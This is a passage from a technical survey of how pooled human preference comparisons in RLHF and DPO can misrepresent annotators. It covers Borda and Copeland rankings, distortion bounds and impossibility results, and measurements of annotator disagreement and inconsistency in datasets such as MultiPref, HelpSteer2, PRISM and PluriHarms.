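Borda counts also depend on which outputs the developer chooses to compare. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result to DPO and to unequal sampling, where each win counts in proportion to how often the opponent appears. In one of their examples, raising a third output's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. They simulated the effect on 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using rewards they estimated from political groups' answers. Changing how often each answer option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. Most of the rankings were therefore robust, but a developer can't tell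 from the size of the pooled dataset whether a given ranking is.

### Average reward is not in the data

No algorithm can recover the average reward from pooled comparisons, as the intensity example shows. Suppose everyone in a second population prefers A with a gap of 0.14. A wins 53.6% of comparisons there too. If each vote comes from a different anonymous person, the two datasets look the same at any size, yet B has the higher average reward in the first population and A has it in the second. Any algorithm has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one.

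Shirali and colleagues prove a general result for users of different types, each with its own reward function. In their model, a rule converts the gap in reward between two outputs into the probability of choosing one over the other. If that rule is continuous and there are at least two outputs and two types, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who always choose the output worth more to them.

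A developer might prefer to maximise the reward of the worst-off type instead of the average. Shirali and colleagues argue that this goal isn't well defined for choice data. A type's choices depend only on the gaps between its rewards, so adding 5 to all of them changes none of its choices. Suppose type 1 values A at 2 and B at 0, while type 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. Adding 5 to type 1's rewards makes B the better output for the worst-off type, while adding 5 to type 2's makes A better. A's average lead stays at 0.5 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) ranks outputs the same way after such shifts. This is a good argument against using comparisons to infer which output is best for the worst-off type, but it doesn't show that the average is fairer. They call the choice of objective a social and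 policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

A little information about annotators makes it easy to tell the population where everyone has a gap of 0.14 from the one in the intensity example. If the developer records two answers from each person to the same comparison, and the second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first, people repeat their answer about 50% of the time in the first population and 86% of the time in the second.

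More generally, Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same annotator are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. They prove that no method of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss over the data, can do this consistently from anonymous votes. They add the estimated variance to the DPO loss as a correction, but the correction is approximate, and the intensity example shows its limits. A population in which 55% prefer A with a gap of 2.42 and 45% prefer B with a gap of 2.61 has the same pooled share and rate of repeated answers as the one in that example, but here A has the higher average reward, by about 0.15.

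A developer can learn the average reward gap exactly if a representative of every type votes on every pair and the developer trains only on the unanimous panels. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the odds that a unanimous panel chose A rather than B are e raised to the sum of the members' reward gaps, so training on these panels recovers the average. In the intensity example, a panel with three A supporters and two B supporters has a sum of 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2. Unanimous panels therefore choose B about seven times as often as A, which is correct because B has the higher average reward.

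Only about one such panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for DPO-style training, where the loss depends on the prompt and outputs only through the probabilities assigned by the tuned and reference models. With more than three annotator types and Bradley-Terry choices, any such loss that guarantees the right answer must discard every panel with a disagreement. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the votes but requires knowing each annotator's type.

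The researchers tested the unanimous-panel method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model's ranking agreed with the average reward in 67.4% of test cases after DPO on pooled labels, and in 71.7% after DPO on unanimous labels. The gain is modest, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra votes the method needs, because the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three agreed.

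### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

Impossibility results can make a problem sound worse than it is. If no method can always find the output with the highest average reward, a developer will want to know how far below that maximum the average reward of a method's output might be.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio that they call distortion: the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. Each user's utility for an output lies between 0 and 1, and users choose by the Bradley-Terry rule with a gap equal to k times the difference in utility. (They write β for k, which is unrelated to the β in DPO.) A large k means that people choose reliably when they care a lot. The key quantity is

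$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

If a user picks the worst possible output over the best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

| Method | No limit on drift from the reference model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D(k) | At least D(k) |
| Nash Learning from Human Feedback | Exactly D(k) | Exactly D(k) |
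| RLHF and DPO | More than D(k), at most D(k)²; at least about k when k is large | Can grow exponentially with k; no bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The lower bound in the first row holds when there are many outputs. It still holds when each user gives several comparisons, provided the method rarely picks an output that loses to every other output.

The proof of that lower bound takes the intensity example to its extreme. When k is 4.6, for example, about 2.3% of users have utility 1 for output A and 0 for every other output, while the remaining users have utility 0 for A and 0.01 for every other output. With these proportions, every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so no method can find A except by luck, even though A's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other output.

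Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible bound without fitting scores. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix beats in pooled comparisons. In the cycle, with no limit on drift, it gives each output a third of the time. In the intensity example, it always gives A, the same mistake RLHF makes. The bound limits the loss from such mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

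RLHF does worse because its scores depend on which pairs annotators saw. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular output C. A tiny minority loves B, while most people love C and mildly like A. B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. The reference model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift from that model keeps C rare after tuning. That leaves A and B, and tuning favors B, which hardly anyone wants.

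This construction requires the compared outputs to differ greatly from what the reference model writes. Many developers draw the outputs from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. In the intensity example, on a utility scale with k = 4, A's supporters get 0.5 from A and 0 from B, while B's supporters get 1 from B and 0 from A. The average utilities are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, a ratio of 1.33. If A's supporters instead got 1 from A and 0.5 from B, every choice probability would be the same, but the ratio would be 1.17. Distortion therefore depends partly on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons cannot show.

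### Three-way choices reveal what pairs hide

If comparisons between two outputs contain too little information, another option is to ask people to choose among three. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this can provide enough information, even if each person answers only once.

In one model of annotator disagreement, each output has a list of measurable features, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that vary between people. If each person makes only one binary choice, the data don't determine how the weights are distributed in the population. For example, if half of the annotators have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those weights are.

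Suppose the user who is panicking about a presentation could get a brisk, mixed or sympathetic reply. The replies differ only in sympathy, scored −1, 0 and 1. Half of the annotators give sympathy a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. Across all annotators, every pair of replies splits 50-50, as it would if no one had a preference. But if each annotator picks a favorite from all three, they choose the mixed reply only 12% of the time and each of the other two 44% of the time. Annotators with no preference would choose each reply a third of the time.

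The general theorem comes from work in econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012), which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for preference training. Unlimited data determine the distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

- People choose among at least three outputs.
- A person's weights are independent of the outputs they see. A system that showed sympathetic replies mainly to people who liked them would violate this.
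- The outputs' features vary freely in every direction around zero. If every sympathetic reply were also long, nobody could separate a taste for sympathy from a taste for length.
- Very large weights are rare enough. Formally, if m_l is the average of the l-th power of the weights' size, every m_l must be finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

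Choices must also follow the multi-option version of the Bradley-Terry rule. These conditions are demanding, and the restriction to weighted sums matters most, since Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward model as an open question. When the conditions hold, though, the theorem offers a way around the impossibility result for average reward, which concerns pairwise comparisons, because a developer who knows the distribution of weights can calculate the average.

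Binary choices can also work if each person makes enough of them. The comparisons must differ in as many independent ways as there are features, and the developer must know the person's choice probability for each comparison. For a realistic reward model, that could require an enormous number of questions per annotator, whereas a ranking takes much less work. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings are the kind of data the theorem requires, but breaking them into pairs and pooling them loses the record of which choices came from the same person.

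Chidambaram and colleagues use the result to motivate EM-DPO, an algorithm that sorts annotators into hidden types. The theorem doesn't show that such an algorithm will find the types in a dataset of ordinary size.

### Does RLHF respect majorities after all?

RLHF works quite well in practice despite these problems, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that under certain assumptions the reward model has two properties that the Borda count lacks in general. The first, Condorcet consistency, means that if some output beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), it gets the highest score. The second, pairwise majority consistency, means that if the majorities form a complete ranking without cycles, the scores reproduce that ranking.

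The main assumption is that each pair of outputs has a single recorded preference, so every recorded share is 0 or 1. These preferences may form cycles. Xiao and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because at most one person usually labels each comparison. For comparisons with several labels, they propose replacing the votes with one label for the majority's choice.

The Borda result shows why this works, at least if the data cover every pair equally. When all shares are 0 or 1, an output's total wins equal the number of opponents it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all of them, and no other output can, so it comes first. Ranking by the number of opponents beaten is called the Copeland rule, and Xiao and colleagues identify it as the rule that training follows in this case.

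So the theorem doesn't contradict the Borda result, but it leaves unclear whose majority preference the model reflects. When each pair has only one label, the "majority" is one annotator's choice.

In the cycle example, if the developer relabels each pair by majority vote, every output has one win and one loss, so the scores are equal again. There is no Condorcet winner, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair instead, the three labels form a cycle only a third of the time. The other two-thirds of the time they form a ranking, and the reward model correctly identifies the winner in those labels, even though the annotators' majority preferences have no winner.

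In the intensity example, majority relabelling makes A the winner, and the reward model ranks it first. The theorem holds even though the model moves away from B, the output with the higher average reward. With a single label, A comes first 53.6% of the time and B otherwise. Under both labelling methods, the model agrees perfectly with the recorded preference.

The theorem is more useful for Siththaranjan and colleagues' three outputs. Majority relabelling gives A two wins, B one and C none, which corrects the Borda count's mistake. Single labels don't correct it, because A and B are equally likely to beat both rivals in the recorded data. The probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B.

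One label per pair is therefore a poor explanation of why RLHF satisfies a group. The assumption is also doubtful as a description of what a real network learns, because a network that treats many prompts as the same contrast effectively pools their labels, and the shares it fits are again fractions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a related caution from Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of related outputs, and the data change as the model does. The caution applies to the Borda theorem as much as to Xiao and colleagues' result, since both treat outputs as separate items on a list.

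Majority relabelling remedies one problem, but it also turns a 51-49 split into a unanimous label, and unanimous labels push DPO toward excluding an output altogether.

### What each aim requires

Of the four aims of preference training, following the majority depends most directly on group-level consistency. It is impossible in a cycle, because two-thirds of the group would prefer another output to whichever one the model gives. Cycles among lower-ranked outputs do no harm if one output beats all the others. The majorities also have to be stable, or the developer will train on the wrong labels. Their size matters less, since a narrow majority only takes more votes to detect. But when there are three or more outputs and the developer fits one score to the raw vote shares, even wide, stable majorities without a cycle don't guarantee that the model will follow the majority.

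The size of the majority on each pair limits how accurately individual votes can be predicted, and a cycle lowers that limit for any model that gives each output a single score. In the 900-person example, someone who knew the majority choice on each pair would predict 67% of votes. Any ranking of the three outputs contradicts the majority on at least one pair, so it predicts at most 56%.

A stable pooled share is not enough to reproduce the spread of views. In the intensity example, 60% of people prefer A, but A wins only 53.6% of comparisons because its supporters choose less reliably. A model that matched the pooled share would under-represent A's supporters, and a developer would need repeated answers or three-way choices to notice. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that RLHF can preserve the ratios in the data when one score fits everyone, but otherwise fails their criterion for representing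 groups fairly.

Consistency helps least when the aim is average satisfaction. The intensity example has no cycle, and its majority is stable in a large enough sample. A wide margin does help if there is a limit to how strongly anyone feels. If no one's reward gap exceeds 4.6, everyone picks their less preferred output at least 1% of the time. The worst case is a group in which 27% prefer B with a gap of 4.6 and 73% prefer A with a gap of about 1.7. A wins 62% of comparisons in this group, and the average rewards are equal, so any pooled share above 62% guarantees that A has the higher average. If gaps can reach 10, the threshold rises to 74%, and if gaps have no limit, no majority short of unanimity is enough.

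## Measurements of how much annotators disagree

To apply the theory to real votes, a researcher can look at how widely annotators split, whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice, and whether a new sample of annotators would produce the same majority. Most preference datasets record too little to check any of these. The measurements below come from a few datasets that kept every annotator's answer or contain the same question more than once.

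The agreement rates usually quoted for early preference datasets are 60% to 75%. InstructGPT's contractors, at 73%, were near the top of that range. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reported that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%, but these figures don't measure how often annotators matched each other. If every comparison in a dataset split annotators in the same proportion, 60% agreement between two annotators would mean a vote of 72 to 28, and 75% would mean 85 to 15. As with InstructGPT's figure, the same averages could also come from datasets with many evenly split comparisons.

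### Divided votes on language model outputs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the individual votes behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. Both datasets consist mainly of open-ended requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of outputs, and four annotators compared each pair. They chose the better output or called a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each output's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

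A pair counted as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Sharper conflicts, in which some annotators significantly preferred one output and others significantly preferred the other, made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. MultiPref therefore had more disagreement overall but fewer sharp conflicts, which could easily be a product of the two answer formats. The original HelpSteer2 release showed less disagreement because its publishers removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

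These percentages depend on how many people label each pair. If the population splits 90 to 10 on every comparison, four annotators will disagree on 34% of pairs, and a hundred will disagree on nearly all of them. A diverging share of 39% can therefore occur even when a very wide majority prefers the same response in every pair.

The kappas suggest that the majorities are narrower than that. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the answer scale. Two annotators who significantly prefer opposite outputs are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as one between a tie and a slight preference. The weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. If annotators simply chose between A and B, a 90-10 split on every pair would give a kappa of 0.64. Splits of about 76-24 and 81-19 would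 give 0.27 and 0.39. The conversion is rough because weighted kappa also depends on ties and preference strength.

### What the annotators may have disagreed about

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes in four classes. The table gives the share of diverging pairs they attributed to each cause. Many pairs had more than one cause, so both columns add up to about 160%.

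| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one output describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
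| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
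| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an output | Annotators miss a false statement or weigh it differently | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not from error. The table suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the outputs. They didn't ask annotators for their reasons or show them the same pair twice. When one output is nearly seven times as long as the other, verbosity is a plausible explanation for any split vote, even if the dissenter chose the wrong output by mistake. Categorizing the disagreements also took judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

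Annotators can interpret an underspecified prompt differently without wanting different things, just as they can with the word "helpful". For around a fifth of diverging pairs, a clarifying question might therefore have helped more than a better way of combining votes.

### How reward models score divided pairs

If a reward model gave two outputs closer scores when annotators disagreed about them than when they agreed, a developer could at least tell where the group had no clear preference. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, using either majority labels or every annotator's label. They then measured how strongly each model's scores favored one output over the other on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

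They report that the models favored one output about as strongly on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every label. The figures show a somewhat larger difference than this summary suggests. For example, a HelpSteer2 model trained to predict combined ratings gave the two outputs scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs with high agreement and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied. Diverging pairs fell about halfway between, at 1.22. But on pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap rose to 1.34, when it should have been smaller.

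Training on every label mostly made the models less confident on all kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, the average share that the Bradley-Terry model predicted for its preferred output fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. Skywork-Reward, a large public reward model, averaged 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

This is consistent with the mathematics of split votes, which concerns pairs whose votes the model has already fitted. On a new pair, the model has to recognise from the text alone that people will disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. These models were better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. The text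 of two outputs therefore contains some information about whether people will disagree over them, and a single score loses part of it.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. They consistently picked a winner when people disagreed, which penalised models for asking for clarification or refusing unsafe requests.

### The same person on different occasions

Ghafouri and colleagues measured within-person inconsistency by finding identical or very similar items that the same annotator had rated more than once. They used PRISM's ratings of model replies and the harm ratings that 100 people gave to prompts in PluriHarms. They counted ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

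For PRISM, the paper gives two rates that are hard to reconcile. The main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs are inconsistent (20%), while an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). For PluriHarms, the main text and appendix both report 36% of 673 pairs. But those 673 pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and according to the researchers' own analysis, four of the seven differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it holds about its students.

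The three prompt pairs that the researchers consider equivalent are a cleaner test.

| Subject of both prompts | Annotators | Share whose two ratings differ by more than 30 | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 90 | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 91 | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

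Annotators contradicted themselves about as often on the app as on the reactor, but the group's average moved by about one point on the app and fell by 15 points on the reactor. On the app, the new wording raised some people's ratings and lowered others', so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. On the reactor, most of the changes went the same way. A developer therefore can't tell from a high rate of within-person inconsistency whether the group's average is wrong.

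Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had rated the same output to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no preference to report. Most of these involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the annotator constructed on the spot, depending on what came to mind, and four to confusion or careless reading. Only one seemed to come from a real but unsettled view. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of the exchanges, and because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

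Expertise doesn't seem to guarantee stable answers. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language technology research and the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals generated from patents, on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, and scored a set of proposals again about three months later. Of the scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point.

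Lin and colleagues interpret this as a change in the experts' standards over time. Ordinary noise could produce a similar result, because two imprecise readings of a stable opinion will also differ. The average change was only an eighth of a point, which is weak evidence of a shift in either direction. A third round of scoring would help distinguish the two explanations, because if standards were drifting, scores from rounds far apart should differ more than scores from adjacent rounds. The sample may also be as small as eight scores, since the three percentages are exact eighths. And an expert can change a score by one point without changing which of two proposals they prefer.

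### Inconsistency is not confined to a few people

If a handful of careless annotators caused most of the inconsistency, a developer could just remove them. To see whether this would work, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in PluriHarms on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the annotator's own ratings}}$$

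The ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the average variance of random sets of the same number of their ratings. For example, if someone's ratings of six privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets of six of their ratings average 900, the ratio is 0.33. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of a stable attitude. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Three language models assigned the prompts to 36 themes, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. They also required at least five ratings per annotator in each theme.

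Most annotators' average ratios were below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The averages formed a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios. In the study's statistical model, about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio was between themes and only about a tenth was between annotators. Removing the worst annotators would therefore leave most of the inconsistency.

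The ratio has a serious weakness as a measure of error, though, because it doesn't compare an annotator's repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who rates a mild privacy prompt 20 and a dangerous one 90 has a large variance within the theme but may be perfectly consistent, while someone who rates every privacy prompt 90 looks more reliable. This could also partly explain why the more inconsistent half of annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, since they may have distinguished more carefully between mild and serious cases.

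The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts, but the details in its appendix don't clearly support that number. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm was above or below 50. They drew from all annotators, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. The more consistent half reversed the full pool's result on 17 prompts, and the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

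Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of about 91, while the two counts together, 28, would be 18.6% of about 150. If the total is 150, removing the inconsistent half flips about 11% of labels, not 18.6%. Some of those flips would probably happen anyway, since any change to the pool can reverse a close vote. To measure the effect of inconsistency, the researchers would need to compare these results with those from removing a random half. The researchers also leave open whether the filtered labels would produce a better reward model.

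### People with stable differences

Some disagreement between annotators is clearly not random. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each answer. The kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator chose "neither" more often than the others, and another chose "contradicts" more often.

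The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the annotator from the label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when it averaged over 50 annotations by the same person. Each person's habits were much easier to detect over many annotations. In a separate check on writing style, the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. The real annotators differed from each other much more than the shuffled ones did.

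This is good evidence that annotators aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about their preferences. The classifier could rely on writing style, such as how long people's explanations are or how often they quote the text, and someone with a recognisable style may have no firm opinion about which of two chatbot replies is better.

### When a group is more reliable than its members

Split-half reliability directly measures whether another sample of people would produce the same majority, which none of the studies above does. The researcher randomly divides the people who answered each question into two groups, takes the majority answer in each, and checks how often the two match.

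*UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half agreement in Place Pulse 2.0, a dataset in which people compared street-view images from 56 cities and chose which of two streets looked safer, livelier, more beautiful, wealthier, more boring or more depressing. Over 100 random splits, the two halves agreed on an average of 83.5% of image pairs, with an average kappa of 0.71. Agreement was lowest for "lively", at 78.4%, and highest for "depressing", at 86.7%.

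Like the share of diverging pairs, this figure depends on the number of votes. Suppose a population splits 70 to 30 on every question. If each half contains one person, the halves agree 58% of the time. With five people in each, they agree 73% of the time, and with 25 in each, about 97%, even though the population's split hasn't changed. The Place Pulse figure includes any image pair with at least two votes, so some of the halves were single people. The 83.5% therefore mixes agreement between individuals with agreement between groups.

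*UrbanAlign* also treats split-half agreement as a ceiling on how well a model could do, but a model could score higher. Either half can differ from the population's majority, whereas a model that always follows that majority mismatches a half only when that half differs from it. If annotators were divided in the same proportion on every safety question, the reported 81.6% agreement between halves would imply that such a model could match either half about 90% of the time.

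For numerical ratings, psychologists have a standard formula for how reliability grows with the size of a group. Suppose that each person's rating of an output is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that person. Let r be the share of the variance that comes from the shared part, which is also the correlation between two people's ratings. When k people's ratings are averaged, the shared part stays the same and the variance of the personal part falls to 1/k of its size. The reliability of the average is therefore

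$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, where R_k is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of k people. If r is 0.35, the reliability is 1.05/1.70 = 0.62 with three raters and 3.5/4.15 = 0.84 with ten. Two panels of ten would therefore rank the outputs in much the same way, even though two individual raters agree rather poorly.

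Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation between two raters, so the formula also gives a rough estimate of the reliability of current preference data. MultiPref's kappa of 0.27 implies a reliability of about 0.59 for the average of its four annotators, and reaching 0.9 would take about 25 annotators. HelpSteer2's kappa of 0.39 implies a reliability of about 0.66 with three annotators and 0.76 with five. If a developer keeps only one annotator's answer, the reliability stays at 0.27 or 0.39.

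The formula assumes people's errors are independent. This assumption can fail, as it did with the reactor prompts, where a change of wording moved many annotators' ratings in the same direction. Suppose r is 0.35 but half of the shared variance comes from a common tendency to overrate long outputs. The reliability of a ten-person average is still 0.84, because both panels share that tendency. But the correlation between that average and what people would want without the bias is only 0.65, and even with unlimited raters it would not exceed 0.71.

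### Separating error from differing wishes

Even when the errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula treats everything that people don't share as error, whether it is passing carelessness or a lasting taste for short answers. The table compares two imaginary populations in which two people's ratings correlate at 0.35. The personal part of each rating is momentary error in one population and stable taste in the other.

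| | Momentary error | Stable taste |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Reliability of a ten-person average | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between one person's ratings on two occasions | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between one person's lasting wishes and the group's average wish | 1.00 | 0.59 |

A model that follows the group's average gives every member what they want in the population with momentary error, but gives many members a compromise that suits them badly in the population with stable taste. Agreement between people and reliability between panels are the same in both populations, so only asking the same people the same questions again can distinguish them. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, and PRISM contains some repeated ratings, but none of the studies above reports both kinds of consistency for the same people on the same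 preference comparisons.

Repeating questions would still not always separate mistakes from different preferences, because an annotator who always skims and picks the longer output, or always misreads the instructions, will give the same answer every time. To find out whether such a person has made a mistake, a researcher has to change something before asking again, for example by pointing out a false claim in the longer output or explaining what "helpful" is supposed to mean. An annotator who then switches was probably making an error by their own standards, while one who understands the point and still prefers the longer output probably wants something different from the majority.

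Measuring how much annotator disagreement harms a trained model requires training models on datasets that differ in a known way, because a count of disagreements does not show their effect. For instance, researchers can deliberately reverse a fixed share of the labels or keep the votes of different groups separate.

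## Experiments that treat disagreement as error

If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, cleaning up the labels should produce a better model. Researchers have tested this by corrupting good labels to measure the damage, discarding comparisons that look doubtful, and giving less weight to annotators who seem unreliable. Cleaner labels often raise the tuned model's scores. But in most of these experiments, one model helps decide which labels to trust and another judges the result, so the gains are weak evidence that the tuned model better matches the annotators' preferences.

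### Adding mistakes on purpose

The simplest design starts with labels that are correct by definition. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses this design on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task, the researchers trained a large reward model on human preference data and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller, 770-million-parameter language model generated eight outputs per prompt, which the researchers paired at random. They labelled each pair by its reward scores, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained the smaller model with DPO. The win rate was the share of held-out prompts on which the reward model scored the tuned model's output above the reference model's.

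The experiments corrupted preference labels in three ways: flipping each label with a fixed probability, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry formula so that most errors fell on pairs with close scores, and adding random error to the scores before comparing them. All three were about equally harmful at the same noise rate. Below 30% noise, raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the tuned model beat the reference model more than half the time.

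For random flips, the mathematics of split votes predicts roughly this curve, a decline that is slow at first and then steep. At the experiment's β of 0.5, a perfectly trained model that started out equally likely to give either output would give the better one 99% of the time at 10% noise, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%.

Later papers have used the study to argue that preference data needs repair. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) cites it for the claim that a ten-point rise in noise can lower win rates by tens of points, but win rates fell that much only when the labels were already close to random. *RE-PO* also cites it for an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. The underlying figures are rates of disagreement with some standard, such as the 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices on one benchmark that differed from the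 ground truth. A crowd worker who disagrees with an expert may have made a mistake or may have a different preference.

One reward model supplied all the correct labels in the experiment, so any label that disagreed with it was an error. This makes the experiment a clean test of error. The same reward model also scored the result, an advantage that most of the later studies lack. But if 40% of the labels had come from people with different preferences, a model that ignored those people would still have counted as a success by the same win rate.

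Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried raising β as a remedy, but it did not help and sometimes made things worse. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap between the true scores helped against the two kinds of noise that concentrate mistakes among close pairs, even when it removed over half the data. It failed against random flips, which are as common among pairs with a wide gap as among close ones. The filter relies on the true scores, so a real developer could not use it as it stands.

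### Discarding doubtful comparisons

A developer can instead use an ordinary reward model to estimate the gap between two responses. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons. They then calculated the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each training pair, which they called the preference difference, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs where it was largest.

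Their justification concerns datasets with one vote per comparison. Let p be the share of people who prefer the majority's choice, and d the score gap in its favor. The loss from a single vote for that choice differs from the loss at the true share by (1 − p)d. Averaging the square of this difference over the dataset, they obtain

$$\text{error} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\bar{p})^2\big] \times \overline{d^2}$$

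where bars stand for averages. The error is small if p is close to 1 and varies little between pairs. However, splitting the average into two factors like this requires p and d² to be suitably unrelated, and the method uses d to estimate p. A simpler argument leads to the same advice. Training treats a lone vote as unanimous, which is closest to the truth when the majority is wide.

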